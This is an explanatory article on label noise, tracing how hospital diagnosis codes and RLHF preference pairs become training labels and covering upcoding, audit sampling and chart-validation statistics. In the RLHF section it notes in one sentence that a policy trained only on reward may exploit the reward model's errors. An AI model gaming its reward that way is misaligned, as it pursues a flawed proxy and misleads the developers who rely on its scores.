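# Label Noise in Administrative Records and What It Teaches About Learning from Flawed Feedback

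## How records and human ratings become training labels

Label noise is the mismatch between the answers in a training set and the correct answers. It matters because most machine learning depends on the answers in its training data. For instance, a program that predicts strokes learns from the records of thousands of past patients, each with an entry for whether the patient had a stroke. Its developers adjust it until its predictions fit the entries. Each entry is a *label*, the answer a model learns to predict for one case. The *recorded label* is the answer in the data, and the *true label* is the correct answer. Label noise includes every difference between the two, whether random or systematic.

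Hiring experts to label data is expensive, so developers often use labels that somebody recorded for another reason. Diagnosis codes are the standard example. Hospitals assign them to get paid, and a database of old insurance claims can hold millions of them. Chatbot developers instead ask people which of two answers is better and train on the replies. In both cases, the label depends on several people doing their own jobs, as well as on the fact it is meant to record.

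### From a patient to a row of data

A hypothetical seventy-year-old woman's left arm goes weak at breakfast and recovers by noon. She may have had a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain that can be a warning sign of a stroke. But other conditions produce the same symptoms, and nobody observed whether her blood supply was interrupted.

The patient first decides whether to go to hospital. If she stays at home, there is no record of the morning. If she goes, she also decides what to mention. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) traced an American hospital stay from admission to billing and identified where errors enter the information. They point out that a patient like this one may report a headache and leave out the dizziness.

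At the hospital, a clerk uses the admitting diagnosis to clear the patient's stay with her insurer, and a physician questions her and orders tests in order to treat her. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no scan or blood test could confirm a transient ischemic attack (TIA), so the diagnosis depended on the physician's skill. In the studies they cite, clinicians' overall agreement on the diagnosis was only 57 percent.

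When the patient goes home, the physician writes a discharge summary in ordinary medical language, with a list of diagnoses (say, "probable TIA") and a plan for follow-up. Software now drafts some of these notes from a recording of the conversation, and the clinician checks them. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the audit office of the US Congress, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 28 percent of clinicians used AI tools for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21 percent two years earlier.

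A medical coder then reads the record and translates it into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The coder's job is to classify the record correctly, not to find out what was wrong with the patient. Under the US rules, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), a physician's statement that a patient has a condition is sufficient for the code, and the coder does not check the statement against clinical criteria.

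The word "probable" matters because the same rules treat it differently for inpatients and outpatients. If the hospital admitted the woman as an inpatient, the coder must code a probable condition "as if it existed", but if it saw her as an outpatient, the coder must leave the condition out and code her symptoms. Two coders can therefore follow the rules correctly and record the same uncertain diagnosis as a TIA in one database and as arm weakness in another.

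A program called a grouper then sorts the codes for an inpatient stay into a payment category, the diagnosis-related group, and the billing department sends the claim to the insurer. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has paid hospitals for inpatient stays on this basis since October 1983. By the time a code reaches the database, it has therefore already served its main purpose of helping to set a price.

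Years later, a developer who wants to predict TIAs obtains the database and has to decide which codes count as a case. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a tutorial for people who build hospital prediction models, describes two complications. One disease usually has several codes, so choosing among them takes clinical knowledge. And because coders mostly work after discharge, the codes don't show when during the stay the patient was diagnosed, which makes them a poor label for a model that has to give warning while the patient is still in the hospital. The developer settles on a list of codes and runs a query. The woman is now a row of numbers (age, blood pressure, medication) with a 1 in the column for TIA, and the row no longer includes the word "probable" from her diagnosis.

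### From a rater's choice to a language model

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. This training alone does not make it helpful or truthful. A developer could pay people to write ideal answers for it to imitate, but people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became famous with ChatGPT, therefore uses people's comparisons.

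Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. This request is the *prompt*. One model answered with only the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. A second model named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The rater judged the second answer better. The two answers and the record of that judgment form a *preference pair*.

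The pair records which answer the rater chose, but not why. The rater may have known that Zuma was out of office, or the second answer may just have looked more thorough or more polite. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raters may favour a longer answer because it appears more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The developer decided which models to compare and what instructions to give, but left the choice between the two answers to the rater.

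From many thousands of such pairs the developer builds a *reward model*, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for the answer. Usually this is itself a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. No rater ever supplied a score, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

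P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The symbols r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, the number 2.718... raised to the power in the brackets. When the scores are equal, P is one half. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 3.0 and the Zuma answer 1.2, the gap is 1.8 and P is 0.86. The formula includes some noise, because the better answer sometimes loses, and does so more often when the scores are close.

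Training fits the model's scores to the recorded choices. For each pair, the developer uses the formula to compute the probability that the current scores give to the recorded choice, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty, and adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. With the scores above, the penalty for the recorded choice of Ramaphosa is 0.15. If the rater had clicked on the wrong answer by accident, the penalty would have been 1.95, and training would have raised the wrong answer's score relative to the correct one's.

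The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves P unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, this means that comparisons cannot determine how good an answer is in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

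In the last step, the language model learns from the scores. It is now called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour, because a policy trained only to raise its score may exploit the reward model's errors. Raters don't see most of these new answers, so the reward model scores them in the raters' place, using whatever it learned from their earlier choices.

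Some developers use an AI judge in place of human raters, and direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes RLHF as one of three main stages that now follow a model's initial training. The first stage teaches the model to follow instructions. The second is RLHF, which uses human preferences mainly to improve style and other qualities that are hard to specify. The third uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

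### Checking a recorded label against a better one

To check the accuracy of recorded labels, a researcher compares the labels in a sample of cases with a *reference standard*, a better source of the same information. For diagnosis codes, this is most often a fresh reading of the patient's chart. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 such studies, 150 of which used medical charts. The comparison sorts the cases into four groups, shown below with invented numbers.

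| | True case | True non-case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as a case | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Not recorded as a case | 28 | 882 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the records show as cases, here 72 of 100, or 72 percent. *Specificity* is the share of true non-cases that the records show as non-cases, here 882 of 900, or 98 percent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of recorded cases that are true cases, here 72 of 90, or 80 percent.

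The positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, and that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The records would then show about 7 true cases and 20 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 27 percent, even though the coding was just as careful. Real codes vary widely on these measures. In the middle half of the results that Campbell and colleagues collected, sensitivity ranged from 44 to 91 percent.

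All three figures depend on the accuracy of the reference standard, and O'Malley and colleagues argue that no true gold standard exists for diagnosis. When physicians reread charts to check the coders, they are measuring how well two readings of the same chart agree. A reviewer who opened the chart of the woman with the weak arm would find "probable TIA" and might well mark the code as correct, whatever had happened in the artery.

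### Two faults that need different remedies

Labels go wrong in two ways. The first is a recording error, as when a developer wants to know which patients had a stroke and a coder has entered the wrong code for some of them. The second is that the dataset accurately records something other than what the developer wants to know. For example, a developer who uses the cost of each patient's care as a measure of need can be misled even if every cost is correct. A recorded quantity used in place of another is called a *proxy label*.

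Preference pairs have both faults too. A rater who means to choose the Ramaphosa answer but clicks the wrong button makes a recording error. Another rater might always choose the longer answer and record that preference accurately, but it is the wrong target if the developer wants to know which answer is more truthful.

Collecting more labels helps when the errors are occasional mistakes, which a second coder or four more raters can correct. It doesn't help when the labels measure the wrong thing. Five raters who all like confident prose will agree with one another, and a developer may mistake their agreement for accuracy. A two-by-two table can miss this problem too. A researcher who checks the cost ledger against the invoices will find sensitivity and specificity close to 100 percent, because the ledger records cost accurately even if cost is the wrong thing to measure.

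Which fault a dataset has depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. An auditor checking whether the woman's code matches her physician's words will find no error. A developer who wants to know whether she had a TIA may have a false positive, and one who wants to know how much care she will need next year has a proxy. The developer therefore has to write down what the true label is before anyone can count the errors.

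A model trained on diagnosis codes learns from a physician's opinion about the state of an artery, much as one trained on preference pairs learns from a rater's opinion about the quality of an answer. In both cases the judgment stands in for a truth nobody recorded directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that reward models approximate what people prefer, while the true reward goes unobserved. Health researchers have had much longer to work on the problem. The studies in Campbell and colleagues' review use records that go back to 1969, whereas the training of language models on human preferences began only around 2019. The comparison does not fit every prompt, however. The woman's code concerned a fact that a better test might have found, and the question about South Africa's president had a right answer, but many prompts have none. On those, as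 Bista observes, two reasonable raters may disagree without either being mistaken.

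## Tracing why a diagnosis code was recorded

The woman with the weak arm has a 1 in the TIA column because a coder followed a rule about the word "probable". A developer who knows this can guess which way the label is likely to be wrong. The same is true of other codes, so before using one, it helps to find out who entered it, which rules that person followed, and what the submitter stood to gain from it.

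Insurance claims usually carry enough detail for a start. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, describes what a claim contains: the dates of service, the provider, the type of facility, and a diagnosis as the reason for the service. With these a developer can sort codes by origin. For an older American the main origins are these:

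| Origin of the code | Who chooses it | What it is worth | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay, traditional Medicare | Hospital coder, from the physician's notes | Can move the stay into a better-paid group | Probable conditions coded as certain |
| Office visit, traditional Medicare | Physician or billing staff | Usually little, since Medicare pays for the service | Old or mild conditions left out |
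| Office visit, private Medicare plan | Physician or billing staff | Can raise the plan's monthly payment | Paying conditions overstated, others left out |
| Chart review or home visit, private Medicare plan | People working for the plan | Can raise the plan's monthly payment | Conditions that nobody is treating |

The last column holds guesses that a developer still has to check against charts. "Usually little" has an exception because Medicare covers some items only for certain diagnoses. MedPAC notes that the claims software typically flags a claim whose diagnosis does not meet the coverage rule, so a physician who wants a patient to get the item has a reason to choose a diagnosis that qualifies.

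### How sicker members bring in more money

Traditional Medicare is fee-for-service, meaning it pays hospitals and doctors for each service they provide. Medicare Advantage (Part C) is the private alternative and had 35 million members in 2025. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care.

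If the sum were the same for everyone, an insurer would do best by avoiding sick people. CMS therefore adjusts it to each member's expected costs. The plan submits diagnosis codes from the member's visits, and CMS sorts them into groups of related conditions, the hierarchical condition categories. Each category has a value, and so do demographic details such as age. Put simply:

risk score = demographic value + sum of the category values

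monthly payment = base rate × risk score

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman with the weak arm belongs to such a plan, that the base rate is $1,000 a month, and that her age and sex contribute 0.5 to her score, diabetes 0.2 and heart failure 0.3. Her score is 1.0, so the plan receives $1,000 a month. That payment can change while her health stays the same. If nobody submits the code for heart failure, the plan receives $700. If someone working for the plan rereads her chart and finds an old note about depression, worth another 0.25, it receives $1,250, or $3,000 more over a year.

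Plans routinely reread charts in this way. MedPAC describes "chart reviews" in which plans look for diagnoses missing from the visit data. Between 2 and 3 percent of all Medicare Advantage members had paying categories that rested on chart reviews alone, with an average of 1.5 categories each. If a developer distrusts chart reviews and deletes their codes, these members will appear to have no paying condition, which may be no more accurate.

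The payment formula also gives plans no reason to look for conditions outside the paying categories. Nor do plans gain anything by recording a mild condition after reporting a more severe one in the same group, because only the most severe counts. If stroke belongs to a paying category and TIA does not, the plan's reviewers will search old charts for strokes and pass over the TIAs. A developer who takes both labels from the same database will then get too many false positives for stroke and too many false negatives for TIA.

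*Upcoding* means submitting a code for a more serious or better-paid condition than the patient has. An added diagnosis can also be correct, since the depression in the old note may be real and untreated. Payment for diagnoses can therefore both raise a code's sensitivity and lower its specificity, and a developer who knows only that coding increased cannot tell which effect was larger.

### What the improper payment rates count

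Every year CMS estimates how much of its spending went to improper payments, which are payments that did not meet the programme's requirements or that reviewers lacked the information to judge. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), the share was 6.55 percent in traditional Medicare, or $28.83 billion, and 6.09 percent in Medicare Advantage, or $23.67 billion. These percentages are shares of spending, so they should not be quoted as the share of diagnosis codes that are wrong. CMS also states that the figures do not measure fraud.

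In 2025, reviewers checked a random sample of about 37,500 traditional Medicare claims to see whether each had been paid properly. MedPAC reports that missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68 percent of the improper payments. If a supplier cannot produce the paperwork for a diabetic patient's special shoes, the whole payment is improper, even though the patient has diabetes and the code is right. A hospital claim may also list a disease the patient does not have without changing the payment, if the extra code leaves the stay in the same payment group. Improper payment rates ranged from 3.2 percent for ordinary inpatient hospital care to 24.2 percent for suppliers of medical equipment, but this difference is unlikely to mean that wrong diagnoses are seven times as common among patients who need equipment.

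The Medicare Advantage estimate comes closer to a check on labels. Reviewers took a random sample of 930 members and looked at whether their medical records supported the diagnoses that the plans had submitted. CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)*, which gives the detailed results for payments made in 2023, attributes only 3.67 percent of total improper payments to missing paperwork. Most of the rest came from diagnoses that the records did not support. Overpayments of all kinds came to 5.51 percent of spending and underpayments to 0.57 percent.

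Even so, the rate is a share of dollars, not of patients. Suppose a plan receives $12,000 a year for each of 100 members, plus $1,500 for each of the 20 with a diabetes code, and five of those codes are wrong. A quarter of the diabetes codes are false, but the overpayment is $7,500 out of $1.23 million, or 0.6 percent. If the diabetes code were worth $15,000, the same five errors would produce a rate of 5 percent.

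The Medicare Advantage rate is also a poor measure of diagnoses that the plan missed. Reviewers sometimes find a condition in a chart that the plan never submitted. CMS used to count these conditions as underpayments but stopped for payments from 2020 onward. Underpayments then fell from 3.55 percent of spending in fiscal 2021 to 0.49 percent in fiscal 2022, so the rate now mostly measures false positives.

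That change, together with a drop in measured overpayments, cut the total rate from 10.28 to 5.42 percent in one year, according to figures in GAO's *Program Integrity* (2026). CMS had changed its method several times, and it says the rates before fiscal 2023 are not comparable with one another, so the totals alone don't show that plans became twice as careful.

GAO also notes that reviewers of improper payments check whether certain documents are present, using a procedure that is not designed to detect falsified ones. Most chart checks have the same limit, because if a clinician invents a disease and writes it into the chart, the chart will support the code.

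### Audits that look where the errors are

In September 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) accused the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers of upcoding. It found that HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, one plan from each company, had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs, and it put the overpayments at almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). A developer can't work out from the overpayments alone how often a code in these plans' data is wrong. That also requires knowing how many codes the auditors checked, how many failed and, above all, how the auditors chose which codes to check.

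The inspector general often audits "high-risk diagnosis codes", meaning those that plans are especially likely to get wrong. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025), on a Humana plan in Louisiana, is one of a series of these audits. Selecting such codes leads to high error rates. In an earlier audit of HumanaChoice, auditors examined nine high-risk diagnoses in a sample of 270 "enrollee years", each covering one member's codes for one year. The medical records did not support the codes in 207 of the 270, or 77 percent, according to Becker's *Humana Medicare Advantage plan received $34.4M in overpayments*.

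That 77 percent does not determine the error rate for the whole plan. A plan might submit 100,000 codes, 2,000 of them high-risk, with 77 percent of the high-risk codes wrong. If 2 percent of the other codes are wrong, the plan has 3,500 wrong codes, or 3.5 percent. If 20 percent of the others are wrong, it has 21,140, or about 21 percent. An auditor who samples only the high-risk codes gets the same result in both cases. For a developer whose label is one of the nine diagnoses, though, the 77 percent is alarming and directly relevant, provided that the auditors' rules for picking cases match the developer's.

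CMS has moved its own audits in the same direction. MedPAC explains that for payment years up to 2017, CMS sampled 201 members from each audited plan contract, spread over low, medium and high risk scores. In the audits of 2007 data, average overpayment rates were well over 10 percent for most of the contracts. For 2019 data, CMS samples from the tenth of a contract's members whose risk scores it expects an audit to reduce the most, and for 2020 data, from the top quarter. This is a sensible way to recover money with a limited staff. It also means that failure rates should be higher in the newer audits than in the older ones even if plans code as before, and that the 2020 rate may be lower than the 2019 rate simply because CMS sampled from a larger share of members.

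Critics accuse UnitedHealth's home-visit programme, HouseCalls, of generating diagnoses to raise the company's Medicare payments. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* that the company had announced the results of an outside review, which found that patients' medical records supported almost 97 percent of the diagnoses from these visits.

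UnitedHealth needs the visits to look legitimate, and the inspector general looks for overpayments, so neither is disinterested. But the two percentages do not conflict, because a company can have support for 97 percent of all its home-visit diagnoses while three quarters of a small, troublesome subset fail. The significance of the 97 percent depends on what counted as support. If the reviewers found the same diagnosis in the notes of a physician who was treating the patient for it, that is decent evidence that the patient has the disease. If the only support was the visiting clinician's own note, the reviewers have shown only that the company documented the diagnosis.

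Either way, the figure is an estimate of positive predictive value against the chart. It does not measure how many conditions the visitors overlooked, and it does not address the critics' main complaint that the visits exist to find diagnoses that bring in more money.

### When every code has support and the totals are still too high

Even if a plan had a good chart note behind every code, its members could look sicker on paper than equally healthy people in traditional Medicare, because the plan had recorded every old and minor condition and the other patients' doctors had not. *Coding intensity* is the number and severity of diagnoses coded for patients in a given state of health.

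MedPAC gives several reasons why coding intensity is higher in Medicare Advantage. Plans document diagnoses more comprehensively, some submit incorrect or fraudulent ones, and clinicians use their discretion differently in borderline cases. A payment is improper only if the medical record does not support the code. The commission therefore expects improper payments to overlap somewhat with the effect of coding intensity, but does not expect the two estimates to match.

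A chart audit cannot measure coding intensity, because the completeness of the charts is part of what differs between private plans and traditional Medicare. Analysts have to compare groups of people instead, which is difficult because people choose which kind of Medicare they join. Suppose two groups have the same ages and sexes, and the average risk score is 1.15 in the private plans and 1.00 in traditional Medicare. If the groups are equally healthy, coding has raised the plans' scores by 15 percent. If the plans' members are healthier, and would have scored 0.95 under traditional Medicare's coding practices, coding has raised their scores by 21 percent. If they are sicker and would have scored 1.05, the figure is a little under 10 percent. The estimate therefore depends on what the plans' members would have scored under traditional Medicare, which is missing from the data.

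The method is in dispute. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, describes a growing public debate over how to compare spending in the two programmes, and calls MedPAC's estimate the most cited. The commission's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimate at an event held by the insurers' lobby in September 2026. The insurers stand to lose money if Congress acts on the estimate, while MedPAC has no revenue at stake but does have an interest in defending its published analysis.

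Developers who train a model on a database that mixes the two programmes should expect the same patient to have more recorded diagnoses in one than in the other. The model may learn to treat membership of a private plan, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of disease.

### Software that writes the notes

AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, can also raise coding intensity without anyone at an insurer opening an old chart. Clinicians may want them simply to save time. One study cited in GAO's briefing on these tools found that they cut documentation time by 20 percent, or two minutes per appointment. But a scribe may also record more than a tired physician would. Where the old note said "doing well, continue tablets", the new one may mention swollen ankles, poor sleep and low mood, and list diagnoses for two of them. Coders accept the physician's word for a diagnosis,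 so if the physician signs the note without removing a diagnosis the software drafted, they treat it like any other.

Other tools work on the codes themselves. Programs that suggest codes to a human coder are already widely used, and newer ones can read the record and assign codes on their own. A developer who asks who entered a code may therefore learn that it was a software product, identified by its name and version number.

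There is little independent evidence on how accurate coding software is. One company that sells it says its product was more than 95 percent accurate at a health system with five hospitals, and saved the emergency departments there more than $1 million a year in coding costs. Even a fair test of such software checks only whether the code matches the note, not whether the note is right.

The recording of the visit would be a better reference standard than the note, because a reviewer could hear what the patient said. GAO points out that some tools do not store recordings or transcripts, which limits what a hospital can check for itself. Without either, a reviewer has only the note, whose first draft the software wrote.

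GAO also warns that the tools could raise health spending if they capture more diagnoses and services than people did. If an insurer's bills rise after a hospital buys a scribe, the insurer has a motive to call it upcoding, and the hospital has a motive to reply that its patients were always this ill and its notes are now complete. Comparing the hospital's claims before and after the purchase cannot settle the dispute, because the number of codes would rise under either explanation. Adding hospitals that bought no scribe to the comparison helps to rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a new payment rule or a bad winter, but it still shows only that the scribe raised the number of codes. To find out whether the additional codes are true, reviewers have to check a random sample of them against the evidence on the patients, preferably without knowing which notes the software wrote.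 They may find that some of the new codes are true and others are not.

### How a code drifts while the patients stay the same

A model treats a code as though it meant the same thing in every row. The effect of a change in coding habits follows from the definitions of sensitivity and specificity. If p is the share of patients who truly have a condition, then

share with the code = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

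Suppose that 10 percent of a hospital's patients have heart failure, and that the code for heart failure has a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The code then appears for 6.8 percent of patients. If the hospital buys a scribe, and sensitivity rises to 80 percent while specificity falls to 96 percent, the code appears for 11.6 percent. Heart failure seems to have become about 70 percent more common, even though the number of patients who have it hasn't changed.

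A model that predicted the old codes well will now appear to predict too few cases. Its developer may retrain it on recent data, and it will then give higher risks to the same people. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the additional codes are correct, which can't be determined from the number of codes. In this example, the positive predictive value fell slightly, from 74 to 69 percent, while the share of true cases that the code misses fell from a half to a fifth.

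Drift also matters when the code is an input and the label is reliable, such as death within a year. When physicians recorded heart failure only in patients who were plainly ill with it, the code indicated high risk. Once their notes became fuller, many people with mild disease also had the code, as did some without the disease. The average person with the code is now healthier, so a model trained on the old records will overestimate that person's risk of dying.

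A developer can start by keeping the origin and date of every code, plotting how often each code appears per month for each hospital and insurer, and marking when a payment rule changed or a hospital bought new software. If a code's frequency jumps at one hospital in one month while laboratory results, prescriptions and deaths stay level, the cause is almost certainly a change in coding. Slow drift is harder to trace to coding because the patients also change over several years.

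## Measuring the error rate of recorded diagnoses

A developer who knows who entered a code, and what they stood to gain from it, has a good idea of the direction in which the errors are biased. To find out how many errors there are, researchers run a validation study, which compares the codes for a sample of patients with a reference standard.

These studies are slow, so it is worth checking whether one already exists. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Validated administrative data based ICD-10 algorithms for chronic conditions*, drew on 61 studies and found code rules for 40 chronic conditions with a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of at least 70 percent. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status*, surveyed observational studies on routine health data and found that only 26.6 percent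 used a validated rule.

### Choosing a rule and a sample

The study starts with a written rule for deciding from a patient's codes whether to count them as having the condition. The rule might require any one of five codes, or two codes on different dates. *Characterizing the Clinical and Genetic Spectrum of Polycystic Ovary Syndrome* compares a broad and a strict rule for this hormonal disorder on the same records. The broad rule matched 41,205 patients and the strict rule 8,340. Reviewers then read 50 charts from each group and confirmed the diagnosis in 30 percent of the broad-rule charts and 98 percent of the strict-rule charts. An error rate applies only to the rule it was measured with, so a developer who relies on a published figure has to use the same rule.

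Next, the researchers choose which charts to read. A random sample of everyone in the database lets them calculate all the accuracy measures directly, but it includes very few true cases if the disease is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2 percent of patients. A sample of 500 contains about ten true cases. If the code catches nine of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60 to more than 99 percent.

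Reading only the charts of recorded cases takes much less work. *A strategy for validation of variables* shows that few charts are needed. If researchers expect a positive predictive value of 90 percent, reviewing 100 charts gives a lower bound of 84 percent, and reviewing 250 raises it only to 86 percent.

But such a study can't measure sensitivity. In the invented table of 1,000 patients from the first section, it would fill in only the top row, with 90 recorded cases, of which 72 are true. Sensitivity is those 72 divided by all the true cases, including the ones without a code, which the study didn't look for. If 28 true cases have no code, sensitivity is 72 percent, and if 280 have none, it is 20 percent. *Validity of algorithms for identifying five chronic conditions in MedicineInsight*, an Australian study that also checked non-cases, notes that many other studies check only recorded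 cases. Audits of high-risk payment codes have the same limitation.

A common compromise is to read equal numbers of charts with and without the code, but researchers then have to weight the results. In another example from Bhasin and colleagues, a rule marks 100 of 1,100 patients as cases, and reviewers read 50 charts from the marked patients and 50 from the rest. They confirm 49 of the marked patients and find 3 true cases among the unmarked. These raw counts give a sensitivity of 49 out of 52, or 94 percent. But the 50 marked charts represent 100 patients, while the 50 unmarked charts represent 1,000. Scaling up the counts gives 98 true cases among the marked patients and 60 among the unmarked, so sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62 percent.

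The corrected figure depends heavily on those three missed cases. Sensitivity would have been 71 percent if reviewers had found two, or 55 percent if they had found four. Bhasin and colleagues give a confidence interval of 55 to 68 percent, which looks too narrow. They estimate that between 84 and 98 percent of patients without the code are true non-cases, and that range allows a sensitivity from about 38 to 82 percent. A researcher who cares about missed cases should therefore read many more charts without the code than with it.

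### Reading the charts

*Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied hospitals in Alberta, Canada. Registered nurses with at least three years of clinical experience read each patient's hospital record and applied a written definition of every condition. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) is a German study of sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs in response to infection. Trained physicians read 10,334 charts from ten hospitals.

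Ideally, reviewers should not know which patients have the code, because someone who knows that a hospital recorded a TIA may be readier to accept "probable TIA" as proof of one. Schwarzkopf and colleagues hid the database codes from their physician reviewers but could not hide the codes that appeared in the charts. Wang and colleagues recommended blinding reviewers in a draft of their guidance, but they dropped the recommendation after a panel of 20 outside experts did not reach consensus on it. Blinding probably makes little difference when the diagnosis is defined by a laboratory value above a threshold, but it matters more when the reviewer has to interpret a physician's hedged sentence.

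Two reviewers should also read some of the same charts independently, to show whether the definition is clear enough for different people to apply it in the same way. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading for rare conditions, because two reviewers who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

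kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each find the disease in 10 of 100 charts and agree on 94. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. In the latest round of the Alberta study, kappa was above 0.72 for 15 of the 17 conditions. The German physicians scored 0.89 on a similar measure for sepsis with organ dysfunction.

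Many studies of medical records don't check how well their reviewers agree. *Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research* cites an examination of 986 such studies, of which 0.4 percent reported reviewer agreement. A follow-up ten years later found that 13 percent had tested it.

### What the charts reveal about the codes

The Alberta study is unusually informative because it measured the accuracy of recorded diagnoses three times over two decades. It covered 4,008 patients in 2003, 3,045 in 2015, and 9,024 in a final group, labelled 2022, who left hospital between 2017 and 2022. Specificity was at least 97.5 percent for every condition in every round. Sensitivity in the final round ranged from 89.7 percent for diabetes to 3.0 percent for peptic ulcer disease. The study's supplement, Pan (2025), *Assessing Validity of ICD-10 Administrative Data in Coding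 Comorbidities*, lists the results for each condition.

| Condition | Patients with it in 2022, by chart | Patients with it in 2022, by code | Sensitivity, 2003 | Sensitivity, 2022 | Positive predictive value, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 18.9% | 17.8% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Metastatic cancer | 5.6% | 5.2% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| Congestive heart failure | 9.7% | 6.1% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 83.7% |
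| Hypertension | 44.4% | 14.5% | 68.8% | 29.5% | 90.5% |
| Depression | 10.6% | 0.9% | 45.5% | 5.9% | 71.8% |
| Peptic ulcer disease | 19.1% | 1.2% | 39.6% | 3.0% | 46.8% |

Between 2003 and 2022, sensitivity fell for every condition except diabetes. Pan and colleagues explain that diabetes differs largely because Canadian coders must code it whenever a physician documents it, while they code most other conditions only when these meet specific criteria. The researchers suspect that sensitivity generally declined because patient numbers rose and coders were under pressure to work faster. A developer who treats a missing hypertension code as a "no" will be wrong about a large share of patients, even though nine out of ten hypertension codes are correct.

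The figure for peptic ulcer needs more caution. Chart reviewers found the disease in 2.5 percent of patients in 2003, 32.4 percent in 2015 and 19.1 percent in 2022, while the share with a code stayed close to 1 percent. The reviewers' 2015 figure is hard to believe. Their definition changed slightly between 2015 and 2022, but that doesn't explain the jump from 2003 to 2015. The reviewers were probably counting something broader than the coders were, in which case the 3.0 percent figure exaggerates how many ulcers the coders missed.

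The German sepsis codes also had few false positives and many missed cases. For sepsis with organ dysfunction, the positive predictive value was 83 percent and sensitivity only 34 percent. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that about half of the true cases had charts that never named sepsis. Only 8 percent of those patients received the code, compared with 62 percent of those whose charts did name it. Even if coders had coded every sepsis diagnosis they read, they would still have missed about half of the cases.

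The coded patients were also atypical. About 42 percent died in hospital, compared with 28 percent of all patients in whom reviewers found the condition. If these codes were used to train a model, the patients labelled as having sepsis would mostly be the sickest ones. Similar patients would also be labelled differently in different hospitals, because the codes' sensitivity ranged from 11 percent in one hospital to 59 percent in another.

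### What a stricter rule costs

A developer who can't correct old codes can still change the rule for deciding which patients count as having a condition. Practical Dermatology's *Wide Variability in Dermatology ICD Code Validity* (2026) summarises a review in *JAMA Dermatology* of 59 studies of codes for skin conditions. The most accurate rules required several codes, a diagnosis by a dermatologist, or a matching prescription or procedure, and their positive predictive values were often 90 percent or more. Most of the studies measured positive predictive value, but only some measured sensitivity or specificity, so the review provides much less evidence about how many patients those rules miss. It found no validated rule for some common conditions, such as rosacea.

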